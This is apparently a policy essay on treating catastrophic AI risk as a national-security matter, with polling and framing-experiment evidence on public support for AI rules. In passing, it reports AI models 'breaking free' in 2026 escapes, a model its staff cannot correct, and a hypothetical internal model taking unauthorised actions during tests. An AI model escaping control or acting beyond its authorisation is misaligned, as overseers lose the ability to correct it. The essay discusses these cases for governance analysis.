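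### What happened when AIDS became a security issue

Public health supplies the classic example of moving a problem into security. In January 2000 the UN Security Council held a meeting on AIDS in Africa, the first it had ever devoted to a health issue. Speakers warned that the disease could hollow out armies and police forces and cause weak states to collapse. The political scientist Stefan Elbe examined the consequences in the 2006 article *Should HIV/AIDS Be Securitized?*

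Elbe saw advantages in treating HIV as a security threat. Presidents and finance ministers who had ignored it as a health problem might pay attention, and a government might more easily justify overriding drug patents. But Elbe also feared that control would pass from doctors and community groups to soldiers and intelligence officers, who could override the civil liberties of people with HIV. A threat-based response might also give scarce drugs to soldiers and officials before the people who needed them most. It could add to the stigma by making infected people look dangerous, after campaigners had worked for years to show that they were not.

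Funding for AIDS grew enormously. In 2003 the United States committed $15 billion over five years to a programme that has since saved millions of lives, although humanitarian and religious campaigners deserve at least as much credit as those who made the security argument. Later research found little evidence that AIDS had caused armies or states to collapse. The security argument therefore helped to raise money even though the link it drew between AIDS and insecurity was largely conjectural, which gives some encouragement to people who would use the same language about AI.

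Elbe's worry about who comes first applies to trusted partners. The June order begins with national security systems and the military, although it also mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. It offers nothing to a hospital in Kenya that runs the same vulnerable software. The stigma could fall on foreign-born researchers, who make up a large part of the American AI workforce. A counter-intelligence officer might see them mainly as a risk.

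### The case for security agencies

None of this rebuts the main practical argument for the security frame, which is that it worked when other approaches had stalled. The administration had repealed Biden's reporting rules on its first day, yet it introduced pre-release review within two months of the Mythos announcement. It acted without waiting for a disaster, whereas drug law advanced only after mass poisonings. The three frontier AI bills had still not passed by early December. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the June order but accused the administration of rebuilding what it had hastily dismantled.

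The security argument also appeals to politicians who would not support a new regulator. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, wanted to go further than the order. He and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal wrote a bill that would make evaluation mandatory, through a programme in the Department of Energy, which maintains American nuclear weapons. The security argument can therefore help or hinder the passage of binding law.

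Some of the work also needs powers and knowledge that civilian agencies lack. To check whether a model's advice on building a nuclear weapon is correct, an evaluator has to compare it with classified designs. Even a developer with excellent security engineers cannot intercept a foreign spy agency's messages to learn that a theft is planned. A product inspector cannot deter a hostile state. The AI Office in Brussels, for example, can fine a careless developer for losing a model, but it has no means of responding to the government that stole it.

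Security officials can also restrain a race. The United States and the Soviet Union limited nuclear missiles from 1972 onwards, and they could trust the agreements partly because each could count the other's launchers with spy satellites. President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969 after his advisers concluded that they added little to American security, and an international ban followed. These cases show that states can reach such agreements while remaining enemies, though Sears explains why it is hard. An agreement on AI would be harder to check from space, because a training run looks much like any other use of a data centre, so intelligence agencies would be needed even more.

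This achievement is fragile because it rests on one president's choices. The June order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, and Trump or a successor could quickly withdraw it. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August lawmakers were already calling the administration's approach "ad-hoc". A statute such as the MONITOR Act would give the review a firmer basis.

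### Accidents, foreigners and the public

Officials who treat AI as a national-security problem tend to ask who might attack, but loss of control may involve no attacker. A loyal developer with good security could still build a model that its own staff cannot correct. The June order would apply to that model only if it were good at hacking and the developer planned to release it. The September accord is broader because it covers alignment during training, but it relies on the companies to enforce it.

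Secrecy can make accidents more likely. In 1975 a reactor near Leningrad suffered a partial meltdown that exposed a dangerous flaw in its design. Soviet officials did not share the full lessons with operators of other reactors of the same type, including those at Chernobyl, where the flaw contributed to the 1986 disaster. If AI developers classified their models' escapes and near misses, their competitors would miss similar warnings.

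National-security vetting treats people outside the United States mainly as suspects or customers. A catastrophe would harm them too, yet Washington decides which of them may use a model and what their governments may learn about it. In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, written for an Indian newsletter, Reddy describes the American system as a problem of access and national sovereignty. A government that fears suddenly losing access has a reason to build its own models, which adds developers to the race and makes it harder to agree on a common limit.

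The American public cannot check the process either, because courts, journalists and voters can't judge a refusal without knowing the standard behind it. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving its own party early access to a powerful model before an election, or holding back a company while a favoured competitor goes ahead. Nobody has shown that either has happened, but under a secret framework honest officials could not prove that it hadn't.

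### The test case under national-security vetting

The developer in the test case could ask the NSA whether its new model counts as a covered frontier model. The answer might well be yes, because a model good enough to help build its successor is probably also good at hacking. But the order would not require the developer to ask, and the 30-day period depends on a planned release to partners. Because the developer is using the model only internally, it could comply fully with the order while continuing to work on the successor.

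If the developer had signed the September accord, its external auditor might see the test results and report them to the independent board committee. The committee could tell managers to stop the work, but neither it nor the auditor would have to inform the government. If officials found out anyway, export controls would be a poor remedy because they could bar the developer's foreign employees from accessing the model, including some of the people investigating the model's unauthorised actions, while letting everyone else continue the work.

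Security agencies would be more useful in dealing with the rival. If it were foreign, intelligence officers might be able to tell the developer whether the rival was two months behind or ten, and help stop it from stealing the model. An estimate of ten months would make it much easier to justify pausing to investigate. But the same officials might see that lead as a national asset and press the developer to use the time to get further ahead.

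## How people respond to different descriptions of AI risk

The Trump administration began vetting AI models without a mass campaign for it, but hazard laws have usually needed public pressure. That pressure tends to grow after people get hurt, as it did after the American drug poisonings of 1937. Catastrophic AI risk has no victims yet, so laws against it depend partly on whether people will support rules against something that has not happened, and on whether the way the risk is described affects their support.

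Surveys on this subject measure three things that are easy to confuse. Concern is how much people worry. Support is whether they favour a particular rule. Willingness to act is whether they would sign a petition, call a politician or change their vote.

People can agree that AI risk should be a priority and still rank AI below other problems. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 poll in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But people can agree with a statement without giving anything up. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States. Respondents ranked AI as less of a problem than war,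 climate change, mental health and unemployment.

### Do extinction warnings distract people from present harms?

Some critics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's capabilities and the likelihood and impact of various outcomes.

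The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines compared with no headlines. The earlier results for capability come from 3,000 Americans surveyed in February 2024, and the earlier results for impact and likelihood come from 3,000 Americans and Britons surveyed that May. The final study, in June 2024, had 4,800 American participants.

| What people rated | Earlier study | Final study |
|---|---|---|
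| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |

"Not significant" here means that the effect could easily be due to chance, after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses. The only sign of distraction is the drop of 0.42, which narrowly missed the usual cut-off for significance and did not recur in the larger study. In the first study, the extinction headlines even made people think AI was more capable of immediate harm. That fits the argument of *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post that cites the experiments. In every group of the final study, participants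 still thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

The experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the distraction claim, but the paper's title overstates the result a little. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said more carefully that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. Reading five headlines once is also very different from years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, points out that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. An agency with ten inspectors would have to divide them between present and long-term risks, even if the public worried about both.

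Hoes and Gilardi also measured whether participants would sign a petition for responsible AI development and, in one study, whether they supported AI policies. The paper's main text reports no results for either measure, so it provides evidence only about concern.

### How much support do rules have?

Support for rules on AI is very high. The table shows three questions from the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), one from ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) and one from Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025). All three organisations favour tighter rules.

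| Sample and date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute: 1,007 likely voters, 10–11 June 2026 | Government tests of advanced models before release, focused on national security risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons | 59% support, 23% oppose |
| Same poll | A formal safety review before release, "just like other products that could affect public safety" | 65% support, 19% oppose |
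| Same poll | A safety review, after a mention of how officials review new drugs, or light-touch oversight that relies mostly on companies' own tests | 68% review, 20% light touch |
| ARI: 750 Republican voters, 8–10 May 2026 | Independent security testing required by law, voluntary testing by companies, or no testing standards | 71% required, 17% voluntary, 12% none |
| Demand Progress: 2,000 adults, October 2025 | Whether companies should have to prove their systems are safe before releasing them to the public | 76% yes, 12% no |

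Some of the wording favors regulation. The Demand Progress question doesn't mention any cost. ARI described national-security testing to Republicans as a plan President Trump was considering, and 77% supported it. When ARI asked about licensing, 50% chose a review like the Food and Drug Administration's and 41% chose a requirement for government approval before release, but those are almost the same policy, and the only other option was "neither".

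But pollsters with no stake in the matter get similar answers. Quinnipiac University polled 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September 2026, after the summer's escapes. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned that future systems could pose an existential threat, and nearly 80% favoured slowing or stopping development to understand the risks better. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. In October, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) covered an AP-NORC poll in which eight in ten wanted AI kept under human control.

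So most people can support a rule against a risk that has had no victims. How strict a rule they will support is harder to tell, because their answer depends on the alternative. When the AI Policy Institute asked about a temporary ban on building systems more powerful than today's, respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safeguards to the ban by 66% to 21%. Campaigners for and against a ban could each cite a result from the same respondents.

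### Would people do anything about it?

Trippenbach and colleagues came closest to measuring willingness to act. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans messages about children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction, with three messages per theme. Respondents said which messages would make them most likely to take an action such as signing a petition or contacting their local representative.

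The survey used maximum difference scaling. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the 18 messages at random and had to pick the most and the least compelling. The simplest score for a message is the number of times people picked it as most compelling, minus the number of times they picked it as least compelling, divided by the number of times they saw it. With 1,063 respondents, each message appeared about 1,063 × 15 × 4 ÷ 18 ≈ 3,500 times. A message picked as most compelling 1,200 times and as least compelling 700 times would score 500 ÷ 3,500, or about 0.14.

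Jobs scored highest, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, particularly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk came last overall. The paper's abstract says it ranked lowest in every demographic group, but in the results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues explain this with three findings from psychology: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage best with things they can relate to their own lives. They say they have not tested these explanations for AI. They also address a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which moved public opinion by depicting nuclear war. They argue that the danger was not abstract to viewers, because they knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. If they are right, the escapes of 2026 may have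 made extinction warnings more persuasive than when the researchers tested them.

The ranking is only relative, so one theme would have come last even if all six had led people to contact their representatives. Respondents guessed what would move them to act, and nobody checked whether they did. Even the top theme may not lead to much action, because people in the researchers' focus groups rarely connected their own jobs to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

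Advocates also ran the test, chose its themes and wrote its messages. Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message could lower the average substantially. Excluding one message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, raised the mental health score to about zero. Better-written messages about extinction might have scored higher. Still, these advocates worry about catastrophe themselves and reported that their own main concern performed worst, which makes the result more credible.

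The best American evidence of how people actually behave is probably November's votes against data centres, though those voters mostly had local nuisances in mind. The consumers who gave up CFC sprays in 1975 did act on a predicted harm, but they only had to switch deodorants.

### Does a security description work better than a safety one?

No published experiment seems to have described catastrophic AI risk to one group as a security threat and to another as a safety or health problem, and asked both groups about the same rule. Two large framing studies looked at other questions. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (FrameWorks Institute, 2026) tested only messages about bias, on 7,867 people. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) varied how it described AI's effect on the environment.

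The nearest comparison is in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a January 2019 report. The researchers gave Americans one of three short articles. The first said the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. The second quoted Elon Musk and warned that an AI arms race could lead to catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. Respondents then said whether they agreed that the country should invest more in military AI, and whether it should cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some advantages.

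Only the second article clearly changed opinions, cutting agreement with military investment by 27%. The nationalist article had little effect. The appeal to common humanity also had little effect, which is discouraging for macrosecuritization. But the last two articles quoted different people, so the difference between their effects may be due to who was quoted. Everyone, including the control group, had first read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment can't show how people respond to descriptions of AI that don't mention an arms race.

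The AI Policy Institute's June poll suggests that responses to the hazard and security framings may differ by party. Among Democrats, 76% supported drug-style review and 56% supported national-security testing. Among Republicans, the figures were 64% and 65%. The institute's report on the poll, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), calls partisan differences negligible, but the parties differed by 12 points on drug-style review and 9 on national-security testing. The security frame may help keep Republican support for a rule, while the hazard frame wins more Democrats. The evidence is weak, because one question offered two approaches and the other asked for support or opposition to a single plan, with different objections attached.

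An experiment to test the effect of wording would not be expensive. Researchers would keep the rule and its stated cost the same and change only the description of AI risk. They would need roughly 1,400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a five-point difference when support is around 65%.

Most voters favor caution on AI even when a poll mentions competition with China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten preferred careful development and two in ten preferred speed to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes an April survey of 2,702 registered voters, most of whom wanted stricter rules even if China took the lead. Still, 69% in the Quinnipiac poll thought it important to keep the lead over China. Politicians often assume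 that mentioning China turns voters against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation". The race argument seems to persuade mainly officials, who can act on it without consulting the public.

People may also be more open to international rules than the security frame implies. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries to choose between regulatory packages. On average they preferred international to national rules, most clearly for military AI. American politicians would find this harder to act on, because in a May Fox News poll (2026) about six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate with other countries, while about six in ten Republicans wanted to act independently.

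### Building support through present harms

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should start with the harms people already feel. In August 2025, when Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI over his death, Google searches for "AI suicide" jumped, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them. The 2023 extinction statement had no comparable effect. Anger about chatbots could therefore create the pressure that Wilson's entrepreneurial politics requires.

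Legislators may give people only what they asked for, such as age checks and crisis-line referrals, which do nothing about a model that a developer runs internally. The new regulator would hire experts in child psychology and test products that the public uses, and politicians could say they had dealt with AI. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that campaigns may get no further than such measures, or may lead the industry to dismiss the whole subject as a moral panic.

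They reply that the same deaths could justify broader measures, including safety testing before release, independent audits, liability and whistleblower protection, which a government could later use against catastrophic risks. They compare this with environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy grew into one lasting agenda, but they don't predict that AI policy will develop the same way.

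The ozone treaty supports their reply better than their own arguments do. Governments were able to extend it to hydrofluorocarbons, which contribute to climate change, without waiting for a new disaster, because the treaty already covered the same industry and had working rules on reporting and trade. American drug law is weaker support, since its main extensions came after more people had been hurt.

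Whether a law on present harms can be extended later therefore depends on the powers it creates. An age-check law gives officials no access to developers' laboratories, so a later legislature would have to start again. An audit law provides that access, and an amendment could add internal models to the auditors' list. Whistleblower protection needs no extension, because an employee can use it to report a dangerous experiment as easily as a dangerous chatbot. In the June poll, likely voters supported a whistleblower bill by 69% to 14%.

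Campaigners may not need to wait for an extension. In the same poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. People already support rules to prevent catastrophe but don't see them as urgent, as they do chatbot harms. A legislator could address both in one bill, but lobbyists would then try to remove the catastrophe rules, which are more expensive and which few voters would be watching.

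### The test case in public

The public would probably never hear about the developer in the test case, because the model has no users and has hurt nobody. If an employee leaked the test results, most people would worry and tell a pollster that the developer should stop. Fewer would call their representative about unauthorised actions in a laboratory test that had no victim and didn't threaten their own jobs or children.

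A law won through chatbot cases would help only if it covered internal models or protected the employee. Officials who preferred to let the work continue could cite the foreign competition. Judging by the polls, most voters would reject that argument if asked to choose, but the developer could finish the successor before anyone asked them.
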